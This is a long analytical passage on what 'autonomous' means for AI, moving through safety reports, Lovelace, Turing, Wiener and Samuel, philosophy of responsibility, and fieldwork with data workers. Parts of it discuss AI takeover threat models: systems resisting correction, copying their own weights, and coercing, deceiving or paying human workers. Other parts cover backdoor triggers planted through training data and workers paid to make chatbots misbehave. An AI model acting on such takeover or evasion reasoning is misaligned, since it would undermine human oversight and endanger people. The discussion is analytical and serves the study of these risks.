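The argument is valid if "autonomous" means self-sufficient from beginning to end, but it doesn't show that the system can't act without a person guiding it. Replacing the word with the property it stands for makes the difference clear. A car's need for a mechanic shows that it isn't self-sufficient, but not that it can't drive across town by itself. Nemer and Sobral conflate such properties when they criticize the story that AI is "autonomous, intelligent and self-sufficient", since evidence that AI isn't self-sufficient doesn't settle whether it is autonomous or intelligent.

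Computer scientists helped create the confusion. Ekbia and colleagues quote a 1996 definition by Franklin and Graesser, in which an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Franklin had said much the same of a thermostat, and Froese and colleagues think such talk is only a loose metaphor. A critic who objects that the agenda came from the designer is right about a definition that computer scientists used, but the objection is irrelevant to how long the agent can work alone.

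### How safety writers change it

People can make a similar mistake when discussing AI safety. They start from the true observation that an agent finishes long tasks unattended, then conclude that it has goals of its own, and then that it could sustain itself without people, though each conclusion needs separate evidence.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) combines different senses of autonomy in one category, "autonomy and control risks". It describes these risks as growing with the autonomy that people grant an agent, which is self-directedness, and it also includes agents that copy themselves, acquire resources and resist shutdown. The grouping is reasonable for sorting safety tests, but giving an agent more permissions doesn't give it the goal of copying itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose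 AI* (2026) likewise uses "autonomy" both for the latitude that developers give a system in interpreting requests and for something that a power-seeking system tries to get for itself.

Companies' wording can be vague too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of more powerful models, classed systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing significantly higher risk, according to Feng and colleagues in 2025. The phrase most naturally refers to operational autonomy, but a reader worried about machines with their own agendas could think it means systems that choose their own goals. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would need a great deal of operational autonomy, but they wouldn't need to choose their own goals or supply their own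 power.

To finish a week-long project, an agent has to keep pursuing a goal and get around obstacles, and the same abilities would help it pursue a bad goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says loss of control requires three things together: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access it needs. In February 2026 it judged that agents couldn't yet work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgment has quickly become dated as agents have taken on longer tasks, but longer tasks bear only on the first condition, capability.

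### What each risk argument needs

Misuse requires the fewest kinds of autonomy. A criminal who sets an agent to break into a hospital's network supplies the goal and pays for the computing, so the agent only has to work well on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for continuous monitoring of models with leading hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, partly because they could power agents that carry out cyberattacks alone. Showing that Claude's goals all come from people wouldn't reduce this danger.

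Researchers divide loss of control into passive and active kinds. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because their competitors have already handed over theirs. For this to happen, a system needs self-directedness and enough competence to make delegation attractive. It doesn't have to resist anyone or have any goal beyond the task.

In active loss of control, an AI works against the people overseeing it. It would need enough operational autonomy to carry out a long plan, a goal that conflicts with what people want, and a tendency to resist correction. The Singapore Consensus describes systems pursuing "their own goals", which sounds like the philosophers' sense of autonomy. But the argument applies equally to a goal that training produced by accident, as with the coin. So if a labor scholar traces all of a model's goals to human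 data, that does not show the goals are safe.

An AI that can copy itself is still not self-sufficient, because the copy needs a server that people power and repair. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights to a new machine, but it still needed a computer to run on. Only the most extreme argument, that an AI might kill everyone and carry on without them, depends on self-sufficiency. None of these arguments depends on constitutive autonomy.

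### When dependence on people limits an AI

AI's dependence on people is a serious reply to that extreme argument. AI runs on electricity and people run the power plants, so AI Impacts, a research group, concludes that for an AI in something like today's society, "murdering all humans is suicide". In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, also argued that human extinction would be hard to cause. His team studied nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. According to The Sociable, their report found that in any of these cases an AI would need four things, including the ability to survive without human maintainers.

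In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain the current AI population. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, agreed. Few of these people are the annotators and moderators described in the ghost work literature. They are more likely to be miners, electricians and chip-factory technicians, who, unlike annotators, could stop a running system by staying home for long enough.

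Lee thinks replacing human workers will be slow. Robots still can't match human hands, and a robot that breaks down every week is not much use. Chip factories also depend on know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he suggests, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, while Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to arrive within 10. She expects companies to train AI on factory know-how because it would be profitable, and expects smarter systems to work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks they might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, though there is very little evidence either way on whether this would work.

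Even if Lee is right, dependence gives an AI a reason not to kill everyone but doesn't prevent it from trying. AI Impacts itself points out that both sides can lose a conflict. A system might misjudge what it needs, have a goal that doesn't require its own survival, or be following the instructions of someone who wants everybody dead. It also wouldn't need a working chip factory on the first day, because chips can last for years. It would only need good prospects of having one before its hardware wore out, though it would need power and repairs sooner.

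A bigger weakness is that taking over doesn't require killing everyone, as the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit group, argued against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The comparison overstates an AI's power, because Germany already had an army in the country. But conquerors do usually want the population alive and working. An AI that needed power-plant workers would have a reason to threaten, deceive or pay them. Their labor would give them power over it only if they knew what was happening and could refuse together, and strikes are hard to organize even against an ordinary employer.

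The number of people the AI needs is therefore critical. Cotra worries about the point at which thousands or hundreds would be enough, because a small group is much easier to coerce or recruit. The podcast host, Luisa Rodriguez, describes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's idea that these people might not need special skills, because superintelligent systems could coach them through construction jobs over their phones. Lee accepts that AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. But he doubts that thousands of people would be enough, and estimates tens of millions, since the work is so spread out. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there to do what its machines can't.

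AI's dependence on people should at least give some warning. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that an AI might take about a year to build what it needed, with chip factories as the main difficulty. That seems very fast given Lee's points about know-how and repair. But the same piece predicts that the robot economy would grow to a size comparable to the world economy's, which would be hard to hide. Cotra wants researchers to map the current supply chain and track how many people AI systems still need. A falling number would show that this dependence was weakening, whatever the systems' goals were.

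People's ability to withdraw their labor also depends on whether they can cope with the consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that hospitals, banks and logistics companies may come to rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would cause serious disruption. They would keep the legal right and the physical means to stop it, but have no workable alternative to using it. Skills can fade quickly, and in a clinical study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, doctors were about 6 percent worse at detecting tumors without AI after several months of using it. Hospitals and grid operators can keep the option of switching AI off by maintaining backup systems that don't use it and regularly practicing the changeover.

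## Whether a system's human origins bear on how it behaves once deployed

According to the origin argument, annotators' work counts against an AI system's autonomy even if the finished system would keep running without them. Versions of this argument are older than electronic computers, and the early ones are useful because they concern machines simple enough to describe completely.

### Lovelace's objection

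The English mathematician Ada Lovelace published *Notes by the Translator* in 1843 with her translation of an Italian engineer's article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To discourage exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could carry out any procedure that people knew how to order it to perform, and they would give the orders on punched cards.

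In the same notes, Lovelace praised Babbage's simpler Difference Engine because nobody had to intervene while it calculated. A person first worked out a few starting values by hand, and the engine could then compute hundreds or thousands of logarithms from them. For the Analytical Engine, people would only have to work out the sequence of operations. She called this preparation a "capital of analytical labour", invested for a much larger return. She rightly saw no conflict between human labor beforehand and independence during the calculation.

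Human clerks once did the same kind of work. *Reading Note G*, an article on Lovelace and clerical labor, describes how Gaspard de Prony's system for calculating logarithms let clerks with little education finish in days what had taken mathematicians months. A clerk who followed Prony's rules originated nothing in Lovelace's sense, but still did the arithmetic without Prony having to be present.

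Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in the paper that introduced his test of machine intelligence. He wondered whether people originate anything either, since a person's "original" work might just have grown from a seed that a teacher planted. He also said that machines often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for a new number.

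Surprise is weak evidence of independence, because a roll of the dice is surprising too. Turing didn't expect the argument from surprise to silence his critics. His better reply concerns learning. He guessed that a program able to pass his test would need no more than about a billion binary digits. Writing that much would take about sixty people fifty years at his own pace of a thousand digits a day, if they discarded nothing. So he proposed writing a much simpler program, similar to a child's mind, and teaching it the rest.

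Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Such a machine can do things that nobody knows how to order it to do, which is a real problem for Lovelace's claim. Annotators today can recognize a polite answer without knowing which of a model's billions of weights would produce one.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that Lovelace's idea had made the public complacent. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Many people wrongly inferred from this belief that a machine made by people must always remain under their control. People can lose control of something they made, just as they can lose control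 of a bonfire built from wood they carried themselves.

Wiener's main example was a checkers program developed at IBM. It scored possible moves using a weighted sum of factors such as the pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining pieces could move. It then adjusted the weights to fit the past games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This is true if control means being able to predict or outplay the program, but the programmer could still switch it off between moves.

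His argument about speed is stronger. People have the right to interfere with a machine, but it may act too fast for them to understand what it is doing until it is too late. He imagined a bottle factory with a program to produce as much as possible. Its owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is following the owner's order and has no will of its own.

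Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's. Anyone who disagreed, he added, had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

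Samuel may well have been right that a machine's intentions come from people, but Wiener's warning didn't depend on machines having their own. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes a 1949 draft for the New York Times in which Wiener had already predicted that machines would give people what they asked for instead of what they should have asked for. The term "subsidiary intentions" is also broad enough to include results that a person didn't foresee or want. Samuel wanted his program to win, and it made moves that he would not have found himself. By the same reasoning, a warehouse full of unwanted bottles follows from the owner's intention to maximize output.

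Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and largely unjustified. That was a fair judgment of the computers built by then, but it rested on how those computers had turned out, and no longer on the principle that a computer's output contains only what people put in. Samuel also faulted Wiener for a more relaxed 1952 article that assumed computers would always be far simpler than brains. So by Samuel's own account, Wiener had been too complacent about what computers would be able to do.

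### Identical systems with different histories

A little notation makes the main objection to the origin argument precise. Let *H* be the history of the labor that went into a system. Let *W* be the trained system itself, meaning its weights and the software that runs them. *E* is its present environment, which includes the user's request, the available tools, the electricity supply and any help that people give while it runs. *B* is its behavior. The objection is that

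*P*(*B* | *W*, *E*, *H*) = *P*(*B* | *W*, *E*).

Someone who knew everything about the system (*W*) and its present environment (*E*) couldn't predict its behavior (*B*) any better by also learning who had made it (*H*). Statisticians say that *B* is conditionally independent of *H* given *W* and *E*, and philosophers of science say that *W* and *E* "screen off" *H* from *B*.

The equation holds because a computer calculates each output from the numbers stored in it and the input it receives. An annotator's ranking can affect the output only if it changed the stored numbers. Suppose one copy of Samuel's program learns its weights from twenty hours of play, while a programmer types the same weights into another copy. The two copies will choose the same move in every position.

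The labor still made a difference. If annotators had consistently preferred rude answers, *W* would be different and the chatbot would probably be rude. But in the equation, past labor affects behavior only through the system and environment that exist now, so an observer who has accounted for both has no further effect to add.

Live human help is part of the system's environment, *E*, so the objection does not affect the impersonation and continuing-dependence arguments. For instance, the operators who approved Julie Desk's emails were part of its environment.

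How a strike affects an online shop's chatbot depends on who strikes and when. If the annotators strike before the developer trains the model, the chatbot will turn out differently or not exist at all, depending on how well other data can replace theirs. If they strike after training, customers won't notice. But if the employees who take over difficult conversations strike, those conversations will stall the same afternoon. The chatbot may also get worse slowly, for example if the shop changes its returns policy and nobody updates the information the chatbot uses. This is also a form of continuing dependence, because the chatbot still needs someone to do that work.

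A labor scholar could reply that *W* is stored human labor. Karl Marx described machinery as "dead labor", and on this view the annotators are in some sense still at work whenever the chatbot answers. This may be a good reason to pay them more or give them a share of the revenue. But unlike a living worker, stored labor can't refuse an order, ask for a raise or go home on the worker's behalf.

### When the history is worth knowing

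The best case for considering origins is that nobody fully understands the weights, *W*. A developer can copy billions of them perfectly and still be unable to tell, by examining them, how the model will handle an unusual request. In practice people have a limited set of test results, *T*, and *P*(*B* | *T*, *E*, *H*) can be quite different from *P*(*B* | *T*, *E*). The labor history, *H*, is then evidence about the parts of the system that the tests didn't cover.

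Knowing how people labeled a system's training data can reveal gaps in what the system learned. If workers circled tomatoes only in pictures of salads, an app trained on those pictures may not recognize a tomato in a sandwich. Knowing how annotators worked can also suggest habits the model has picked up. Annotators who rank answers too quickly to check the facts may favor confident ones, and the model may learn to sound confident when it is wrong. Knowing when the data was labeled helps predict drift, since a model trained on two-year-old labels may not fit a world that has changed since.

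A simple calculation shows how far testing can replace evidence about how a program was trained. Two companies are considering a program that reads invoices, and have heard different accounts of its training. One has heard that rushed workers with no knowledge of accounting labeled the data, and expects the program to read 20 percent of invoices correctly. The other has heard that accountants labeled it, and expects 80 percent.

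The Beta distribution is a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after *s* successes and *f* failures it becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). The pessimistic company starts with Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.20, and the optimistic one with Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.80. They then test the program together on 100 invoices, and it reads 90 correctly. Their new estimates are:

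- Pessimist: (2 + 90) / (10 + 100) = 92/110, or about 0.84
- Optimist: (8 + 90) / (10 + 100) = 98/110, or about 0.89

The test shrinks their disagreement from 60 percentage points to about 5. Each company had in effect treated the labor history as worth 10 trials, so the 100 real ones outweighed it. With only 10 real trials and 9 successes, their estimates would still be 55 and 85 percent. A more confident pessimist, starting with Beta(20, 80), would also expect 20 percent at first but would reach only 55 percent after all 100 invoices. So the labor history matters most when there are few tests, or when someone has very strong evidence about how it affected the system.

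The calculation also assumes that future invoices and working conditions will resemble those in the test. If all 100 invoices were typed in English, the companies have learned very little about handwritten invoices in Hindi, and most of their original disagreement about those remains. If a clerk quietly corrected the program's mistakes during the test, the 90 percent score measures the combined accuracy of the program and the clerk.

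Rare failures are harder to rule out. A program that fails disastrously once in every thousand uses has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 tests without such a failure. Sabotage is even harder to rule out. Someone with access to the training data might teach a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase, and even a million ordinary tests would probably miss this. A record of who handled the data could be more informative than those tests.

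Labor history is useful to safety researchers because evidence about how people made a system can point to dangers as well as weaknesses. For example, a model trained on thousands of human accounts of fraud may have learned how to commit it.

Logicians use the term genetic fallacy for judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. That would have been a good reason to doubt the idea if nothing else had supported it, but chemists have since confirmed the ring by experiment. Dismissing a program's measured success because underpaid people labeled its data is the same fallacy, but it is reasonable to consider who labeled the data when deciding what to test next.

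### Whether an action is the agent's own

Some philosophers think a person's autonomy depends partly on their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competence, such as self-control and rational thought, and authenticity, or having desires that are one's own. Harry Frankfurt's influential account of authenticity concerns how a person's mind is organized now. If someone acts on a desire, wants to be moved by it and has no reservations about it, for Frankfurt "it really does not matter how he got that way". John Christman and Alfred Mele think it does matter, because autonomy also depends on how a person came to have their desires.

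Mele's main argument in *Moral Responsibility* (2025) is about manipulation. He imagines an exceptionally kind woman who has worked hard to become that way. Overnight and without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. Many people feel that she isn't to blame. A woman who had developed the same values through her own choices would be to blame, even if the two were psychologically identical when they acted.

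Mele defines his position as the claim that someone can be responsible for an action partly because of how they came to be in the state of mind behind it. With a different history, they could have been in the same state of mind and done the same thing without being responsible. Mele and Frankfurt would therefore make the same prediction about what the woman will do that morning, but they disagree about whether to blame her for it. So Mele's view doesn't support the claim that a machine's history limits what it can do.

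Even as a theory of responsibility, the view that an agent's history matters doesn't obviously count against trained machines. Mele's condition excuses people when manipulators suddenly reverse long-standing values for which those people were responsible. A newly trained model had no such values to reverse. Mele also considers "instant agents", imaginary beings that come into existence with a complete set of beliefs and values, and he leaves open whether one could be responsible for its first action. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's stricter theory requires people to have come to see themselves, based on appropriate evidence, as agents whose choices have effects and whom others can fairly praise or blame. A newly trained model would probably fail that requirement, but it could still carry out tasks such as running a company's payroll.

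Everyone's character has causes they didn't choose, so a theory that judges autonomy by history has to identify which causes undermine autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that follows, try to distinguish histories that undermine responsibility from those that don't. Someone who denies a model's autonomy because of its history needs a similar distinction. "People labeled its data" is too general a reason, because other people also shape everyone who goes to school.

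How an AI system was made matters for judging the people who built it. Suppose two hospitals use identical diagnostic programs, and both programs miss the same tumor. One developer had paid specialists to check its training labels, while the other had ignored warnings that its labels were wrong. The programs behave identically, but the second developer is more to blame.

### Relationships and meaning

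Some early feminist critics thought the ideal of autonomy required people to reject social relationships. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, later feminist philosophers, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, tried to rehabilitate the concept. Their approach, relational autonomy, holds that relationships can support a person's independence as well as damage it. This challenges the origin argument because it drops the assumption that an autonomous agent can't owe its abilities to others.

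Some relational theories are more demanding. The Philosopher gives the example of theories on which a woman can't be autonomous unless she has self-esteem or sees herself as equal to others. These conditions can affect behavior, because someone who has learned to think her own judgment is worthless may not refuse an unreasonable demand. But the effect works through her present beliefs and circumstances, the human counterparts of *W* and *E*. If a model didn't count as autonomous on another theory because a company controls all its permissions, that might accurately describe the model's status, but it wouldn't settle whether the model could work for a week without help.

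Mackenzie and Stoljar suggested that worries about oppression have little to do with the old debate about determinism. Holroyd, in *The metaphysics of relational autonomy*, argues that the two are connected. If Holroyd is right, relational theorists also have to explain why some outside influences destroy a person's autonomy while others help create it.

Donald Davidson took the importance of history furthest, in a 1987 thought experiment. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges a dead tree into an exact replica of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to carry on writing philosophy. Davidson argued that Swampman's words mean nothing and that it has no thoughts, because it never learned those words by encountering the things they refer to. Mele notes that this view is controversial, and that it implies a being that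 came into existence fully formed couldn't yet perform any action.

The Swampman story depends on nobody being able to tell Swampman from Davidson. Similarly, a vending machine will accept a perfect counterfeit banknote, even though the note's origin means it isn't real money. If history determines meaning, it may also determine whether a machine's output counts as a lie, but someone could read that output and send their savings to a criminal either way.

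For language models, Davidson's view may reverse the usual conclusion. Swampman's problem is that it has no connection to the people and objects its words seem to be about. A language model has at least an indirect one, because its training text came from people who had seen and eaten tomatoes. Nemer and Sobral could cite Davidson to support their claim that labor gives AI systems their meaning. If they are right, human origins are part of the reason a model's words mean anything, rather than a reason to call its intelligence an illusion.

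### The comparison with raising a child

Turing's comparison of training with education is the most natural answer to the origin argument. Parents and teachers spend years on a child, but if the child becomes a surgeon, nobody thinks that those teachers are performing the operations. This refutes the claim that nothing can act independently if other people's work made it what it is. Training a model still differs from raising a child in several important ways.

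Children take part in their own upbringing. Mele imagines a kind little boy, Mickey, whose values manipulators replace overnight with those of a nastier child. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next morning, partly because he had already begun to shape his own values by learning from what he did. Michael McKenna, in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, thinks history shouldn't matter for beginners like toddlers, whose first values are a matter of luck anyway.

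A developer has much more control over a model than a parent has over a child, and in this respect resembles Mele's manipulators. It can copy the model, restore last week's version or train a trait away overnight. This control is a good reason to hold developers more responsible for their models than parents are for their adult children. It also lets developers correct a model in ways that parents can't correct a child, provided they notice the problem in time.

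Turing assumed that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child, but a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He also observed that a teacher who can only reward and punish gives the pupil very little information. The same is true of some data work. An annotator who chooses the better of two answers provides at most one bit of information, so a million such choices provide at most 125 kilobytes, about as much as 20,000 words of plain text. These choices can have a large effect on how a model behaves, but most of what it knows has to come from elsewhere.

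Grown children can usually feed themselves and keep learning from experience, while a model needs people to supply its electricity and hardware and to update its weights. These differences affect how long a system can remain useful without people. But they concern its present design and environment, and would be the same if no annotators had helped train it.

The comparison is most misleading for testing. An examiner who watches a teenager drive for half an hour can assume a lot, because people's eyes and brains are so similar. If the teenager stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat, the examiner needn't check whether they would stop for one in a yellow coat. A driving program could pass the same test and still fail in ways no human driver would, so it needs far more varied testing. A record of what its annotators labeled is a good guide to which coats and street scenes to try first.

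## Fieldwork with data workers and engineers, and what it shows about capability

A record of how people built a system can help predict its behavior, but companies rarely publish one. Outsiders mostly learn about data work by asking the people who do it. A few researchers have also spent months inside companies and laboratories, watching engineers get machines to work. These studies are the best evidence of what the hidden labor involves, and some writers also treat them as evidence about the machines. The publisher's summary of *Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), a book about data workers in Venezuela, says that today's AI "is not artificial, autonomous, or intelligent". Interviews could support that claim only if the workers or researchers had been able to observe how the finished systems behave.

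### What data workers see

Julian Posada, a sociologist at Yale University, interviewed 38 data workers and analyzed web traffic and the instructions that annotators receive. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), the opening of his book, describes a family who returned to Venezuela after losing their income in Colombia during the pandemic. The 13-year-old son opened an account on Hive, a labeling platform, and began marking cars, signs, buildings and roads in pictures. His first earnings were 18 cents. His mother later identified supermarket products, and his father labeled items in warehouses. Their best-paid job, called "Beast Mode", was labeling objects in apartments filmed from ground level. The footage may have come from a robot vacuum cleaner, a guess based on the camera height.

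According to *Platform Extractivism* (2026), a Democracy Now! interview with Posada, the workers earned as little as 50 cents an hour, and most didn't know who they were working for or why. Posada said a worker "would just see the tasks". The boy could have told a researcher what he drew boxes around and what he earned, but he had no way of finding out whether any car later recognized a pedestrian.

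Surveys reach more people but cover their jobs rather than AI systems. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) posted a questionnaire as a task on two platforms in 2024 and reported 639 complete responses in *Data Work in Egypt*. The workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour. The 133 questions covered topics such as devices, income, schooling and family, and none of the 12 sections concerned how well any AI system performed. The researchers also count watching videos and liking posts for money as data work, because recommendation algorithms learn from this activity. Their sample may therefore include people paid to mislead algorithms, along with those who help train them.

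The International Labour Organization's surveys in India and Kenya are also mainly about working conditions. They found hourly pay of between $1.10 and $3.90, and *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* reports from them that data workers averaged more than 40 hours a week. Some content moderators had to finish a task every 50 seconds. This focus is typical of the field. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers published between 2015 and 2024 and found that many dealt with unequal power, the invisibility of workers' contributions and platform accountability.

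Workers who evaluate products see more of the systems than annotators do. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a study of data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 people, whose median wage was $15 an hour, and interviewed 15 of them. One interviewee, Kirn Gill II, rates Google search results for a contractor. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and he ranks the results shown side by side. He can say which version did better on that search, but people's searches run whether or not he is working.

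Other workers in the study had to make a chatbot misbehave. One described having two hours to get the AI "to break", with no pay if it didn't. People in this job can describe a model's failures in detail because their income depends on finding them. But workers have nothing to submit when their attempts fail, so a researcher who collected only the successful attacks would get a poor idea of how often attacks work.

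The study's best evidence of continuing dependence on people comes from Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the consulting firm Accenture who works on Google projects. She said that since her team started using AI tools, it feels as if the writers spend a quarter of their day answering complaints about errors. They search each document's version history to see whether the tool or a writer made the mistake, and they have to fix the tool's errors before the client sees the text. The tool's output therefore needed human correction to meet the client's standard. Her account doesn't give an error rate, because the same amount of time could go to many small errors or a few difficult ones, but someone could find the rate by counting errors in the version histories.

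For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months in Bangladesh interviewing 34 people and observing training centers for about 60 hours. Fifteen of the 34 did data annotation. Others designed logos, built websites or wrote text, and many did several of these jobs. Rahman and Sultana use "ghostcrafting" to mean the ways such workers build and sustain AI systems while staying hidden. Some of the practices they describe sustain the workers more than the AI systems. For example, freelancers pose as Americans to get better pay, and hide their phone numbers inside images so that clients can pay them directly and avoid the platform's 20 percent fee.

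One of their findings suggests that software can do more than clients realize. A transcriber told them that she uploads recordings privately to YouTube, downloads the automatic captions, corrects them and sends the result to her client. A job that used to take two or three hours now takes 20 to 30 minutes. The client is paying for human transcription but software does most of it, which is nearly the reverse of humans impersonating AI. Another participant said that clients were hiring fewer people because they were using automated tools instead. In the American survey, 52 percent of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed it would replace their own. These beliefs don't prove that it will, but many of these workers evidently think AI's abilities are real.

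The Data Workers' Inquiry is a project of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Weizenbaum Institute. Krystal Kauffman, who was on the panel at its launch, has written that there are people behind every seemingly autonomous system. The project puts data workers in charge of the research. Each participant chose the questions, the methods and the form of the results, which include reports, documentaries and zines. Workers may ask better questions about their own jobs than an outside researcher would, but leading the research doesn't give them access to a client's test results.

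### Watching engineers at work

An ethnographer inside a laboratory can see things that annotators and audiences can't. In the robotics laboratory that Miller and Hauser studied, an unseen operator ran the demonstrations. A visitor might have thought the robot was acting alone, but anyone in the room with the operator could see who was moving it. Such an observation establishes who did the task, though only for that robot on that day. A benchmark score couldn't establish this, because a hidden operator would raise the score too.

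It is harder to say what the robot could have done without the operator. The engineers may have used an operator because the software always failed, or because it failed one time in five and important visitors were coming. Engineers also steer robots by hand to test a new arm before anyone has written software for it. An observer could tell these cases apart by watching the robot's attempts without an operator, including the ones nobody outside the lab sees. *Behind the Curtain* draws on a year in a robotics lab, which gives a much better idea of a robot's reliability than a two-minute video of its best run.

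The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky spent 19 months at a San Francisco start-up he calls AllDone, which ran a website connecting customers with local services. *Working Algorithms* (2017) describes two groups of workers who filled gaps in its software. Contractors in the Philippines did routine information processing, such as matching customers' requests with suitable sellers. Phone agents in Las Vegas helped users who were confused or annoyed by the system. Much of the service therefore depended on live human work that its customers couldn't see.

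Shestakofsky also found that people did some tasks because they were too hard for the company's software, and others because its engineers could have automated them but hadn't found time. As the company grew, managers kept changing which jobs went to people and which to software. Someone who knew only that people matched the requests might have concluded that software couldn't do it, when the company had found it cheaper to hire contractors than to pay engineers to write the program.

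Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google made the most direct connection between data work and how well a system performs. For a 2021 paper whose title begins "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Most worked on systems for high-stakes uses such as health care and conservation. Data cascades, the paper's subject, can start with a hurried annotator's bad labels, but also with a team's choice of images:

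1. A team collects clear, well-lit images because they are easier to label.
2. The model learns from them and does well on a test set made from the same kind of images.
3. The team installs the model in the field, where dust covers the lens or wind moves the camera.
4. The model makes mistakes, which may go unnoticed for a long time because the test results were good.

Ninety-two percent of the practitioners recalled experiencing at least one cascade. This figure doesn't measure what share of AI systems fail or how badly, but it shows that the problem is common among teams like theirs.

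Interviews with workers help explain where bad data comes from. A rater in the American study had five minutes to check a video for rule violations, even if the video was three hours long. More than four in five respondents said they were at least sometimes given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialized answers they weren't qualified to judge, and told them to rate the parts they understood. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of the clients who commission data work, concludes that their practices also undermine the quality of the data.

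Data cascades suggest that human labor before release helps make a system more independent afterward. If careless labeling produces a system that needs constant correction, careful labeling should produce one that needs less. Cascades are therefore poor evidence for the view that AI can't be autonomous because people made it.

### Who gets interviewed, and when

Researchers can't draw a random sample of data workers, because nobody outside the companies has a list of them. In *Deeply Embedded Wages*, an earlier article from the same project, Posada (2024) says platforms keep the number and characteristics of their workers confidential. He found people through open groups on Facebook, Discord, Reddit and WhatsApp, then asked them to introduce colleagues. Workers who belonged to no online group and had no friends in the business had little chance of being included. Posada acknowledges that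 his recruitment method makes it hard to generalize from the results.

Each way of gaining access favors different people. Rahman and Sultana recruited through training centers, a nonprofit organization, social media and referrals, so people who had taken courses are probably overrepresented in their sample. The American researchers tested their survey on union members, then circulated it through social media and worker networks, and workers with grievances may have been more willing to answer. The survey of ghost workers that UCLA Anderson Review describes targeted people active on several platforms and wasn't meant to be representative. Gray and Suri both worked at Microsoft Research, and few independent researchers could have arranged their five-year study of four platforms, including one that Microsoft runs.

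*How do platforms pay data workers?* draws on data supplied by Remotasks, another platform that many Venezuelans used. The data covers hours, quality, bonuses and payments for every Venezuelan worker in one of its programs. The researchers wanted to replace what they call largely anecdotal evidence about irregular payments, and they interviewed former workers to compare their perceptions with the records. They could study the whole program only because Remotasks was willing to share the data.

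These samples can show that something happens. One reliable account is enough to establish that a child labeled street scenes for money. But we can't estimate from 38 interviews what fraction of data workers are children, and even a perfect random sample of workers wouldn't show what fraction of AI products need live human help. That would require a sample of products, because a researcher who starts with people doing hidden work will always find hidden work.

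Nondisclosure agreements remove some of the most useful testimony, because the people who know most about a client's unreleased system are often the least free to discuss it. Of the 34 people in the Bangladeshi study, six had been pressured to sign one, and clients had threatened eight with legal action for including finished work in their portfolios. An American worker complained that such agreements kept job details off a résumé. Some participants in the Data Workers' Inquiry chose complete anonymity, which protects them but can make it harder for others to check which system they worked on.

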